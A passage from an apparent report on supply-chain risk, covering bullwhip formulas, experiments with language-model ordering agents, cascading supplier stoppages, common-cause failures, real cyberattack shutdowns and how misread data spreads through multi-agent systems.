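where L is the lead time and p is the number of periods in the forecast average. Simchi-Levi, in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*, a set of MIT lecture slides, defines L as the lead time plus one period. With L = 2, an order that A places at the end of week 1 arrives at the start of week 3.

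The formula follows from the ordering rule in the example above. Each week's order equals (1 + L/p) times the latest week's demand, minus L/p times the demand of the week that has just left the average. If demand in the two weeks is independent, the variances of these two terms add up to (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² times the variance of demand, which expands to the formula. With L = 2 and p = 5, the multiplier is 1.4² + 0.4² = 2.12, so the variance of A's orders is at least 2.12 times the variance of demand.

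If each company in a chain sees only the orders from the company below it, the factors multiply. Three stages with L = 2 and p = 5 give at least 2.12³, or about 9.5. If every company instead bases its forecast on the same customer data, the lead times are added before the factor is calculated, and a total of L = 6 gives 1 + 12/5 + 72/25 = 6.28. Shared data reduces the effect but does not remove it, because each company still has to cover its own delay.

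The figure of 9.5 is a lower bound. Carrying the rule through all three stages exactly gives about 13.5, because A's orders are not independent of each other. A large order brings a small one five weeks later, and the large one leaves C's average in the same week that the small one enters it. Smoother forecasts help more than shared data in this example. If the three companies averaged over 20 weeks instead of five, the exact figure would be about 1.9 even without shared data, but they would also take months to notice a lasting change in demand. Sharing data can also spread errors. If E had passed A's sales figures straight to B and C, the typing error would have reached all of them at once.

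Chen, Drezner and colleagues, in *The Bullwhip Effect*, a book chapter, set out the assumptions behind these numbers:

- demand in each period is independent and comes from the same symmetric distribution
- the lead time is fixed
- every company orders in every period, up to a target that it recalculates from a moving average
- a company can return excess stock at no cost, so an order can be negative

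The last assumption is unrealistic, but their simulations suggested that it matters little. The one-stage bound is exact when the target is a simple multiple of the forecast, and the formulas for several stages assume such a target. Recalculating safety stock every week makes the swings larger. Exponential smoothing, a common forecasting method that gives recent weeks more weight, also amplifies swings more than a moving average of equal accuracy. A company that never changes its target passes demand on unchanged. The formulas leave out batching, discounts, rationing and human error, so they describe the growth that occurs even without these factors.

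### Language models play the Beer Game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles in the Beer Game to language-model agents. Each agent sees its own stock, its backlog and the latest order from its customer, then decides how many cases to order. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week on. They ran each setup 30 times and compared the costs with those of teams made up of more than 100 Georgia Tech students.

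The best setup used Qwen-3 4B, a small open-weight model (one results table labels it Qwen2.5 3B Instruct), with a spending cap and shared data on customer demand. Its costs over 20 weeks averaged 652, 80% below the students' average of 3,207.

That mean is a poor guide to what people can do, because four of the 11 student teams did very badly and raised it, even after the researchers had dropped a twelfth team with a cost of 208,920. The median team cost 1,735, and the best cost 695.5, close to the best agents. The agents' costs were about 62% lower than the median team's. GPT-5 mini without any help cost 2,142, which is a third below the students' mean but above the median team. Long and colleagues cite earlier research in which experienced managers and students got similar results in the game, so using students is probably a smaller problem than using the mean.

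The averages also hide how much the agents' results varied. In a 25-week version, the models without any help produced these costs over 30 runs:

| Model | Mean cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation | Deviation as a share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 1,772 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 2,103 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 406 | 26% |

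Customer demand, instructions and starting stock were identical in every run. A company that got a good result from one test of GPT-5 mini could easily incur twice the cost the next time. Newer releases have since superseded all three models, as well as the older GPT-4o mini used in some of the tests.

### Agent bullwhip

Long and colleagues call this problem agent bullwhip. In the ordinary bullwhip effect, B's orders vary more from week to week than C's within a single run. To measure agent bullwhip, they repeat the game 30 times with the same customer demand and compute how much each company's order for a given week varies across the runs. Agent bullwhip occurs when this variance grows from one company to the next up the chain, or from one week to the next within a company.

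Both happened with Qwen-3 4B. The retailer's orders barely differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The spread also widened over the weeks. A slightly larger order in week 3 changes the stock in week 5, which changes the order in week 6, and so on. The agents' orders did not stabilize, even though the agents received feedback on their costs throughout.

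To separate the sources, the researchers split the variance of an order into two parts:

Var(q) = Var_D(E[q | D]) + E_D(Var[q | D])

Here q is the order and D is the whole path of customer demand. The first part, the demand part, measures how much the average order changes when customer demand changes. The second, the decision part, measures how much orders still vary when demand is exactly the same. In a test where customers bought four cases every week, the demand part was therefore zero, but orders still became more variable up the chain and over time. The usual remedies, shared sales data and smoother forecasts, mainly reduce the demand part, so they would leave much of this problem in place.

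A common way to reduce random errors in language models is to ask the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 samples per order and then with 100, but the runs still differed widely and extreme orders still occurred. The researchers attribute this to a poor underlying policy. The models overreact to backlogs and neglect goods already on the way, so taking more samples repeats the same faulty reasoning.

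That can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that was merely bad would produce the same bad run 30 times. Presumably the samples also split so evenly between several order sizes that the winner changed from run to run. The chain then does the rest. In the researchers' simplified model, the decision part at company k is at least

2(σ₁²Γᵏ⁻¹ + σ₂²Γᵏ⁻² + … + σₖ²)

where σⱼ² is the random variation that company j adds to its own stock target, and Γ, which is always above 1, is the growth from one company to the next. Voting can shrink the σ terms but leaves Γ as it was. If voting halves every company's random variation, it halves the bound, and whatever remains still grows at each step. Like the formula of Chen and colleagues, this result allows negative orders and assumes a simple forecasting rule that the language models may not follow.

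### Caps, shared data and further training

The simplest remedy was a fixed spending cap for each agent, which stopped it from ordering huge amounts when it ran out of stock. In the 20-week game, the cap cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini, 39% for GPT-4o mini, 41% for Llama 4 Maverick and 3% for Qwen-3 4B. It helped Qwen-3 4B more in the 25-week game, cutting its average cost by 22% and its highest cost by 45%, and reducing the deviation between runs from 26% to 12% of the mean.

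The cap in the 25-week test was twice the total customer demand, which the experimenters knew but a real company would have to guess. Long and colleagues acknowledge that a loose cap gives little protection and a tight one can block a justified order. The kind of cap matters too. A six-month budget would have let A's mistaken order through, since 400 housings would use only a small part of it. A limit on week-to-week changes in order size would have caught the mistake.

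The researchers also tested an orchestrator, an agent that sees the whole chain and passes selected information to the others without making decisions for them. When it shared only current customer demand, costs fell by 38% for GPT-4o mini, 25% for Llama 4 Maverick, 18% for GPT-5 mini and 7% for Qwen-3 4B. When it added five weeks of history and an analysis of how much demand varied, GPT-4o mini's cost reduction grew to 69%, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Sharing data on stock and goods in transit helped little and often made the swings larger.

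Older models responded differently to such data. In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported a bullwhip effect in all five models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. When the agents received information about their partners, one of the ratios for Qwen-2.5-72B fell from 13.78 to 4.45. (These are ratios of standard deviations, so they are not comparable with the variance ratios above.) GPT-4o's ratio fell almost to zero, but because it began to copy its partners, the drop is not good evidence of better planning. A company therefore can't assume that more data will make an agent's orders steadier and has to test each model with the data it will get. In the brake-housing chain, E is the natural orchestrator.

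Further training gave the largest gains. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play groups of simulated games, compared the costs within each group, and adjusted the model to make the decisions behind cheaper games more likely. They trained one model on data from all four roles, then gave each company its own copy, which received only that company's data. Average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, the highest cost from 2,847 to 1,353, and the deviation from 26% to 13%. Adding a spending cap to the trained model improved it only slightly.

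When four separate models were trained with the same method, each on its own company's costs, the chain did worse than with the untrained model. Long and colleagues attribute this to the lack of information about costs across the whole system. But the version of joint training that gave the results above also scored each decision by the later costs of the company that made it. It differed in training one model on all four positions, so pooled experience may matter more than a shared cost target.

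A, B, C and D can each cap their own agent right away, but joint training requires them to agree on one model. Because the training used simulated games, they might be able to do it without sharing their order books. The simulator would still need realistic costs and delays for every plant, and B has reasons to keep its figures private.

### Newer models in two other chains

Two experiments from November 2026 used more recent models and reached different results about the bullwhip effect. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, adapted a classroom factory game into a chain of retailer, distributor, factory and supplier. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash or GPT-6 Luna, all small models set to low reasoning effort. Amar compared them with two scripted policies, one that ordered exactly what its customer had ordered and a textbook policy that ordered up to a target. Each model played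 six games of 12 periods, three of them with a fire at the supplier.

All three models amplified the variation in demand. In the games without a fire, the variance of the supplier's orders was 130 times that of customer demand with DeepSeek, 52 times with GLM and 13 times with Luna. The ratio was 41 with the textbook policy, and at most 1 at every stage of the chain with the policy of copying the customer's order. The chain earned less with the models than with the scripted policies in five of the six combinations of model and condition.

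Much of the amplification came from batching. DeepSeek and Luna ordered nothing in 39% to 60% of their decisions and then bought in large lots. One typical Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0 and then 24 units. Batching makes sense when every order carries a fixed cost, but the game had no such cost. The swings persisted even though the agents used most of their public messages to share orders, stock levels and forecasts.

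Amar's reruns confirm the variation that Long and colleagues found. With the same demand and settings, the ratio for Luna's supplier was 8.0 in one run and 134.2 in another. Luna's factory seemed to react strongly to the fire in one set of games and hardly at all in the other. Each condition had only three demand sequences, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The finding that DeepSeek and Luna amplify demand is more reliable because it held in both sets of games.

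When a call to a model failed during the experiment, the software recorded an order of zero. This happened in 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions in the first round, and the failures looked like batching and rule-breaking until Amar counted them separately. The same could happen between companies. If A's agent crashes and its system sends C an order for zero housings, C's agent will treat it as a collapse in demand and cut its own order to B. C's supervisor would need a separate signal that A's agent had made no decision.

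By contrast, *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) found that without a typhoon, orders varied less than customer demand at every company and with every model. The simulated chain ran from an overseas factory through a port to an importer, a wholesaler and a retailer. The study tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol over 40 simulated days, also at low reasoning effort.

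Better models may explain part of the contrast, but the design of the games probably matters too. In Joo and colleagues' game, daily demand jumps between 0 and 8 units and the agents know the distribution, so an agent that orders about 4 units every day gets a ratio near zero. In Amar's game, demand stays close to 12, so even moderate batching produces a huge ratio. Even with steady orders, the four chains cost 4% to 77% more than a simple rule of ordering up to a fixed target, mainly because Opus and Sonnet held too much stock.

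The researchers then added a typhoon warning. On day 11, all four companies learned that the typhoon had a 50% chance of closing the port. On day 15, an update raised the chance to 70% or lowered it to 30%, and on day 16 the port authority announced its decision. The probabilities were accurate. For comparison, the researchers used a rule under which only the importer stocks up, by the amount it can expect to lose. When the update raised the chance to 70%, that rule led to 14 extra units on order across the chain.

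| Model | Extra units ordered during the warning | Average rise in cost from having a warning | Share of the supply line that its agents counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | 17.0 (about 3%) | 69–90% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | 26.3 (about 4%) | 47–80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | 61.9 (about 7%) | 52–84% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | 169.4 (about 16%) | 27% or less |

The warning raised the average cost of every chain that language models ran. The cost rose on all ten demand sequences for Opus and Sonnet, but the rise for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. A scripted importer that stocked up by half the expected shortage gained a little from the same warning, so the information had some value to a buyer who used it sparingly.

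Part of the loss came from retailers and wholesalers, which ordered extra although the port supplied only the importer and they had no direct reason to stock up. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler drained the importer's stock around the time the port closed, and the importer's backlog tripled. Sonnet's agents also repeated the mistake that Sterman saw in people, who counted only about 34% of their supply line. The agents counted less, and at the retailer and the factory they ordered more when more goods were already on the way. Before a company hands over its ordering, it can test whether the agent orders less as its outstanding orders rise.

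Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are current models, so this experiment is better evidence about present agents than the Beer Game results are. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra come from slightly earlier releases than GPT-6.2. The sample is small, with one wording of the instructions and ten demand sequences. Each model answered each situation only once, so Joo and colleagues can't separate a model's random variation from the effect of demand.

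All these chains are much simpler than the one that makes brake housings. They carry one product along a single line of companies at fixed prices. No foundry has to choose between two customers for the same furnace, and no buyer can negotiate a later date or cancel. The experiments therefore can't reproduce the duplicate orders and mass cancellations that Lee and colleagues describe, although agents could make both easier. Real planners also phone each other when an order looks odd, which would stop some errors early. In each game, all four companies used the same underlying model, so they shared its tendencies. A, B, C and D would probably buy their agents from different vendors, and none of these experiments tested whether mixing models reduces the swings or makes them worse.

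## How stoppages spread through suppliers and shared services

When one plant stops, its customers can keep working only while their stock lasts, unless another supplier steps in. The stoppage can reach them through missing parts, computer systems that no longer exchange data, or a service they all use. Distorted orders, by contrast, waste stock and capacity but leave every plant running.

### From a failed furnace to an idle assembly line

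Suppose B's furnace fails before the Monday morning shift. A fits 20 housings a day and keeps 40 in its warehouse. C has 60 raw castings in stock. D has 20 castings on a truck from B to C and 20 finished housings on a truck from C to A, and both trucks arrive that morning.

D loses work first, because B has nothing to collect. C machines 20 castings a day, finishes the last ones on Thursday evening and stands idle on Friday. A's line stops on Wednesday of the following week. A can run for 7 working days, which is the stock between the furnace and the assembly line divided by daily use (140 / 20).

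A's own stock level gives little warning. Trucks from C arrive as usual through Friday, so the stock stays at 40 all week. If A's agents watch only that figure, A's planner learns of the problem on the second Monday, when no truck comes, and has two days left. A message from B on the first morning would have given the planner seven days.

A single substitute supplier may not be enough to keep A's line running. If another foundry already had the right moulds and supplied 5 castings a day from the first Monday, A's line would still stop during the ninth day. A would need four such foundries to replace B. In practice, each would first have to make moulds, and A would have to test sample castings before fitting them to a brake.

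Once A stops building cars, it also stops needing seats and tyres. Suppliers that never dealt with B then lose their orders as well.

### How hard the part is to replace

Rolf, Inoue and Lang (2026), in *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network*, ran 119,000 simulations of such stoppages on a map of about 77,000 firms in the world's car industry. The "agents" are simulated firms that follow simple rules. When a supplier fails, each customer asks up to three possible replacements a week until its stock from that supplier runs out. Carmakers and their direct suppliers hold about 12 days of stock on average, and firms further up the chain hold about 35. A replacement serves its existing customers first and has about a quarter of its current output to spare. A customer that finds no replacement becomes disrupted itself and may drop out of the network.

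The researchers compared two rules for which firms can replace a failed supplier. The looser rule accepts any firm that shares a product with the supplier, while the stricter one requires the firm to offer something similar to the lost part. For example, Bosch's Korean subsidiary lists 101 products, but its recorded deliveries to Beijing Hyundai consist of two engine electronics items, so a rival maker of door modules could not replace those deliveries. When a well-connected supplier failed, an average of 3 or 4 further firms dropped out under the looser rule and about 16 under the stricter one.

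The size of that gap is uncertain because the database listed the delivered products for only 6% of the links, and the researchers filled in the rest statistically. Under all the other assumptions they tried, the stricter rule still made the cascades between 1.2 and 18 times larger.

Most lost parts had hundreds of possible suppliers, and the damage came from the few that did not. Among the quarter of parts with the fewest alternative suppliers, 30% of customers failed after losing their supplier, compared with 4% for the quarter with the most. The customer's size and its dependence on that supplier made little difference.

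Counting a supplier's customers is therefore a poor way for a carmaker to find its riskiest suppliers. A ranking by number of customers found 18 of the 50 suppliers whose failure did the most damage, while an index built by Rolf and colleagues found 32. The index estimates how likely each customer is to fail, mainly from the number of alternative suppliers, and adds up the expected failures over three steps down the chain.

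Firms that drop out of this model never return. This assumption fits a bankruptcy better than a furnace failure that B can repair in two weeks, so the simulated losses are a poor guide to how long a real stoppage would last.

### Cascades between plants and computer systems

Plants also depend on computers. B casts in slots that E calculates, and E can calculate them only while data arrives from the plants. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) analyses what happens when two networks depend on each other in this way. In its example, power stations rely on computers for control, and the computers rely on the stations for electricity.

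In the model, every node in one network depends on one partner in the other. Some nodes fail at random, and their partners fail with them. Surviving nodes that are cut off from the largest connected group in their network also fail, and so do their partners. Those losses break up the second network, cutting off more nodes there and causing their partners in the first to fail. This repeats between the two networks until no more nodes fail.

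Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node, and S the share still working at the end. For randomly linked networks,

one network: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))

two coupled networks: S = p(1 − e^(−kS))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a surviving node still connects to the largest group. The coupled version squares it because a node has to be connected in both networks. A single network keeps a working core as long as p is above 1/k, and the coupled pair needs p above 2.4554/k. With four links per node, that means 25% for one network and about 61% for two. Solving the equations for k = 4 gives:

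| Nodes that survive the initial failure | Still working at the end, one network | Still working at the end, two coupled networks |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | none |
| 30% | 9% | none |

The single network shrinks gradually, while the coupled networks go from 37% working to none after losing another 1% of nodes. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, identifies this abrupt collapse as the main difference between the two cases. To a supervisor, a system can therefore look damaged but stable shortly before it fails completely.

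Buldyrev and colleagues also found that hubs, the few highly connected nodes in a network, no longer protect it from random failures when it is coupled to another network. A single network with hubs withstands random failures well because they rarely hit a hub. In coupled networks, a hub may depend on a poorly connected partner, as when a large carmaker's parts orders all pass through one small server.

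Most of the model's assumptions don't hold in real supply chains. The model leaves out stock, repairs and time, so A would stop at the same instant as B. It also counts a small group of companies as failed once they lose contact with the rest, although A, B, C and D could coordinate by phone and keep making brakes for a while. Many plants also depend on outside computers for only some of their work. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010) extends the theory to networks that depend on each other only in part, which is closer to a factory with its own backup systems.

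In other respects the model is too optimistic. In the model, a node keeps working as long as any path connects it to the core, but a carmaker needs every part. If 299 of A's 300 suppliers deliver but the brake housings don't arrive, A can't finish a car. The 61% is therefore not a safety threshold for any actual industry. The model is more useful for showing that two networks can collapse together even if each looks robust.

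### When the backup fails for the same reason

A could protect itself by buying housings from two foundries. Suppose each is down 2% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time, or about three and a half hours a year.

Now suppose that a tenth of each foundry's failures come from a cause that hits both, such as a regional power cut. This is common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent units fail for one shared reason. If q is the share of time that each foundry is down and β the shared part of its failures, then

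P(both down) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.2% and the second about 0.03%. Both foundries are therefore down at once for about 0.23% of the time, or 20 hours a year, nearly six times as long as if they failed independently. A third foundry with the same exposure would reduce the figure only to about 0.20%, and adding more could not bring it below 0.2%, because the shared cause stops them all. A would do better to find a second foundry on a different power supply.

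Rolf and colleagues simulated an earthquake, the classic shared cause, using the geography of Japan's 2011 disaster. The five main Japanese carmakers each bought from 294 to 484 suppliers in the affected region. The simulated quake never hit the carmakers directly, but all five failed in at least 94% of the runs, even at the lowest severity. In 34% of the later failures, the firm had lost several suppliers at once, compared with 21% when the initial failures were scattered at random. The researchers cite an estimate that the real earthquake lowered Japan's economic growth in the following year by 0.47 percentage points, and would have lowered it by 0.21 points without supply links out of the disaster area.

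Shared software creates the same exposure even when suppliers are far apart. A's two foundries may be in different countries and have different owners, but if both get their casting slots from E, an outage at E leaves both without a schedule. Two competing scheduling services may also rent servers from the same cloud provider. A's buyers would see contracts with two different suppliers and have no reason to suspect a link.

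The Atlantic Council's *Critical infrastructure and the cloud* (2023) warned that essential services increasingly depend on cloud computing and urged policymakers to manage that risk. In industry, dependence on a single vendor is already common. In a survey of nearly 700 IT and security professionals by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, 58% said their organisations would shut down or be unable to operate within a year if their main automation vendor disappeared (Muncaster, 2026, *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*). Only 20% had a fully working programme for managing such outside risks. A vendor's disappearance is more drastic than an outage, so the 58% figure is weak evidence of what a few hours offline would do.

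AI models add another kind of shared cause. If the agents at both foundries run on the same model, an outage at the model's provider can halt both. A shared error of judgement is harder to notice than an outage. Both agents might underestimate how long a new alloy takes to cool and promise delivery dates that neither plant can keep, and both foundries would appear to be running normally until the housings were late. Two agents that share a model can still behave differently, since Long and colleagues found that one model can place very different orders in the same situation. Sharing a model still raises β, but nobody has published a value of β for industrial agents that A could use in the formula.

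### Toyota, Jaguar Land Rover and a shared air traffic service

On 1 March 2022, Toyota stopped all 28 production lines at its 14 plants in Japan because of a failure at one supplier, Kojima Industries, which makes small interior parts such as cup holders and USB sockets. According to Bloomberg's *Toyota Idles Japan Plants as Supplier Hit by Cyberattack*, Kojima confirmed that its server had been hit by a suspected ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. Kojima's machines were undamaged, but the Associated Press reported in *Toyota’s Japan production halted over suspected cyberattack* (2022) that the supplier's system could no longer communicate properly with Toyota or monitor production.

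The one-day stoppage affected about 13,000 vehicles, according to Arab News' *Toyota halts all plants in Japan due to cyberattack* (2022). The Toyota subsidiaries Hino and Daihatsu also paused some plants, according to Carsales' *Toyota shuts down 14 Japanese factories* (2022). The Star's *Cybersecurity nightmare in Japan is everyone else’s problem too* (2023) puts the cost to Toyota at roughly $37 million and adds that Kojima needed months to return to something close to its old routines. Toyota announced in *Resumption of Operations at Domestic Plants from March 2 (Wed.)* (2022) that every line would restart the next morning. Kojima had not yet restored its system, so the two companies must have found some way to manage without it.

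Jaguar Land Rover's stoppage in 2025 spread from the carmaker to its suppliers. After a cyberattack in late August, the company shut down its IT systems, and its main UK plants built no cars for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a non-profit body that classifies cyber events, estimated that the attack cost the UK £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion) and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The carmaker had nearly a thousand direct suppliers and thousands more indirect ones. Some suppliers cut pay or laid off staff, and at least one took out a personally backed loan to stay in business.

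The estimate is modelled on data up to 17 October 2025, when the recovery had barely begun, and assumes a return to full production in early January 2026. In the model, each week without production cost Jaguar Land Rover's UK factories £108 million. Five weeks come to £540 million, less than a third of the total. The rest comes from the slow restart, IT repairs, and losses at suppliers and dealers, so a company that plans only for the days without production would fail to account for most of the losses.

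These suppliers had lost their customer, so they needed cash, and holding stock did not help them. The attack had also disrupted the carmaker's invoicing, so some suppliers were waiting for money they had already earned. Jaguar Land Rover said on 25 September that it had increased its invoicing capacity and was working through a backlog of supplier payments (*Statement on Cyber Incident*, 2025). The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the supply base, as National Technology News reported in *Jaguar Land Rover hack estimated at £1.9bn as fallout hits suppliers*. A loose group of cybercriminals first claimed the attack, but by June 2026 investigators saw Russian involvement, according to The Star's *A US$2.5bil whodunit* (2026).

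Both carmakers' stoppages began at a single company, whereas the failure of a shared service reaches all its users at once. The Cyber Monitoring Centre draws this contrast between Jaguar Land Rover and the CrowdStrike software failure, which disrupted thousands of firms simultaneously. *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a more recent example, from aviation rather than manufacturing. An IT failure at NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK, cost the economy an estimated £33 million. An airline can't hire a different controller for the same airspace, just as B can't get its slot from another scheduling service if A, C and D all use E.

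Two of these failures began with attacks on ordinary business computers and one with an IT fault. AI agents caused none of them, but the failures are relevant because agents depend on the same connections. Toyota's plants stopped even though Kojima's machines worked, because the two companies could no longer exchange information about what to make and ship. If agents handle all of that exchange, people may lose the ability to take over when the connection breaks. That ability is already scarce. In the SANS survey that Muncaster reports, only 15% of respondents said they were fully capable of running critical operations by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% did not know whether they could.

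### Whether agents contain a stoppage or spread it

Agents could contain a stoppage by reacting sooner. Gieger and Metzger write that detecting a disruption, deciding what to do and acting once took days and can now take minutes. In the example, each day saved means 20 more housings. B's agent could report the broken furnace on Monday morning, and A's agent could contact every suitable foundry before lunch.

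Simulation gives this some support. *CASCADE* (2026) removed each of 84 producing suppliers in turn and tested how agents replanned production and transport. In 73 cases, a workable recovery plan existed both for a central planner and for agents that coordinated among themselves. The remaining companies could exceed their normal capacity by up to 30%, at 50% extra cost per unit. Real foundries often lack that much spare capacity. The simulation also removed only one supplier at a time, so the agents never had to compete with other companies affected by the same failure.

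A faster search solves the problem if A would otherwise run out of time before finding a foundry, but not if no foundry has furnace time to spare. Rolf and colleagues included both limits. Customers could search only while their stock lasted, and replacement suppliers had little spare capacity. They didn't test the two limits separately, so we can't tell from their results how many failures faster agents would prevent.

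Speed can also make things worse if all buyers move at once. Gieger and Metzger warn that companies with similar data and optimisation logic could amplify demand for the same suppliers, transport capacity or stock. Suppose B also casts parts for four other customers that each need 20 castings a day, and five other foundries can each spare enough for one customer. If all five buyers' agents pick the cheapest foundry, one succeeds and four are refused. If each picks a foundry at random, between three and four succeed in the first round on average.

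If the foundries have enough total capacity, this crowding only causes a delay. The four rejected agents try the next foundry, and within five rounds every buyer has a supplier. Agents that need minutes per round would lose little time, but human buyers who need a week for each request for quotes would run out of stock. If only two of the five foundries have room, three buyers will go without, however good their agents are. The castings will go to the fastest or highest bidders, even if another buyer's plant is closer to stopping.

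Competition for replacement suppliers can also spread the stoppage to companies that never bought from B. In the simulation by Rolf and colleagues, a replacement supplier always serves its existing customers first. A real foundry's agent might instead accept a higher bid from A and postpone a regular customer that makes pump housings, whose agent would then start its own search. Duplicate bookings by worried buyers would further increase demand.

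The simulation may also understate crowding because its customers choose suppliers partly at random, with a preference for firms they already know. The Stuttgart agents that Dietrich and colleagues built always took the cheapest offer, and queues formed even without disruption. A company could program its agent to choose at random among several acceptable offers, but it would sometimes pay more than a rival whose agent always took the cheapest.

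Neither the argument about crowding nor the case for fast replanning has been tested in practice, because few companies yet run agents that coordinate with one another. The first comes from Gieger and Metzger's reasoning and from arithmetic like that above, while the second relies on simulations with convenient assumptions.

Crowding is also hard for any one supervisor to notice. A's planner sees that an agent has found a new foundry within its price limit. The foundry's shift leader sees a good week for orders. The pump maker that loses its slot doesn't know about the furnace at B. Reid and colleagues describe failures of this kind as arising between agents, where no single organisation's controls can reach them.

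A can reduce its exposure before a breakdown, for example by paying a second foundry to keep a set of moulds and reserve some furnace time, under a contract that puts A ahead of new customers in an emergency. A's agent would then have confirmed capacity on the first morning and would not need to join the rush. A would have to pay for the reserve even in months when B's furnace works, and the foundry must not sell the same hours to B's other customers.

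## How misread and malicious messages pass between companies

A message can arrive intact, in the right format and from an authorised sender, and still cause the wrong action. Nothing has to break for this to happen, so alarms for a failed furnace or a lost connection do not go off.

### One date with two meanings

Suppose A's agent orders 100 castings from B, to be sent straight to C for machining, with a delivery date of Thursday. In A's system, the delivery date is the day the goods arrive, but in B's it is the day they leave the foundry. B's agent accepts the order, and A's agent books C's machines for Thursday morning. B finishes the castings on Thursday afternoon. D collects them that evening and unloads them at C on Friday morning, after C's machines have stood idle for a day.

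None of the companies' monitoring reports an error. The message contained a valid date in the correct field. B's system finds that the dispatch matches the promised date, and D kept to its booking. On Wednesday, A's system shows a confirmed order and no notice of delay. Even if the agents had exchanged structured statements of the terms before closing the deal, both would have stated Thursday. The first person to notice the problem is probably a machine operator at C, who may not know what A and B agreed.

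Afterwards, A's records show a late delivery and B's show an on-time one, and each is correct by that company's definition. If this happens every week, A's agent may start ordering a day earlier, which solves the immediate problem but hides the cause. If C keeps spare castings, people may not notice the problem until the stock runs low.

Two companies can use the same message format but give fields such as "deadline" or "authorised" different meanings, which Reid and colleagues call semantic divergence in their 2026 report. They cite a warning from the security organisation OWASP that a hostile agent could exploit such differences.

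The problem also occurs inside one organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a hypothetical power cut. An agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail but cannot yet carry a full load. An agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally. They switch everything on, and the substation fails again.

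### One wrong figure and four agents

In the same 2025 report, Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical manufacturer whose supply chain runs on four agents, all belonging to one company. The forecasting agent analyses market data well but misreads a bar chart in a quarterly sales report, taking "10.5K units" for "105K units".

The procurement agent calculates the materials needed for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery. The production agent receives the forecast and confirmation that the materials are coming, so it rearranges the factory schedule, moves workers from other products and books overtime. The logistics agent reserves a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states. The company has committed millions by the time managers notice.

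Each later agent's action would be reasonable if its input were correct. The material order agrees with the forecast only because it was based on it, so it gives the production agent no further evidence. Unlike in the bullwhip effect, where the quantity grows from one company to the next, the quantity here is ten times too large from the start and stays the same, while the cost of acting on it grows.

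If the four agents belonged to A, B, C and D, the wrong figure would reach the suppliers as an ordinary order. They would have no sales report to check it against, and A could not undo their purchases itself.

Reid and colleagues propose to measure the damage by planting the "105K" error in an isolated simulation and adding up the unnecessary material, overtime and transport costs. They call the result the financial amplification factor, but it is a total, since a misread digit has no cost of its own to divide by. It is therefore most useful for comparing two versions of one system, such as with and without a limit on order size. They would also show the resulting plans to a supply chain manager and measure the "time to discovery", how long the manager takes to trace the problem to the wrong figure.

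It is hard to tell from the cost which agent made things worse. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes measuring this by scoring each agent's output for false content and subtracting the previous agent's score. A positive result means that the agent amplified the error, and a negative one means that it reduced it.

### How far errors spread in tests

An outdated notice can mislead a whole team of agents. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent in a team a plausible but obsolete notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six common frameworks they tested for building such teams, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in teams with a reviewer or quality-control role.

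In frameworks where one agent coordinates the others, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, while one that began with an ordinary worker reached only 10% to 16% of them. In the brake-housing chain, E is the coordinator.

Xie and colleagues model the spread like an infection. Let β be the chance that an agent adopts an error from one neighbour in one round of messages, and δ the chance that an agent drops it again. At first, the error gains ground if

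βρ > δ

where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how densely the agents are connected. If n agents all read each other's messages, ρ is n − 1. For teams that broadcast their messages, the researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. With four agents, βρ is 1.11, about 44 times δ. To stop the growth without better correction, the designers would have to cut β to about 0.8%.

In a strictly one-way chain, nothing returns to the sender, so ρ is zero and the rule predicts no growth. An error can still travel the whole length of the chain, and the researchers estimated β at 0.92 for chains.

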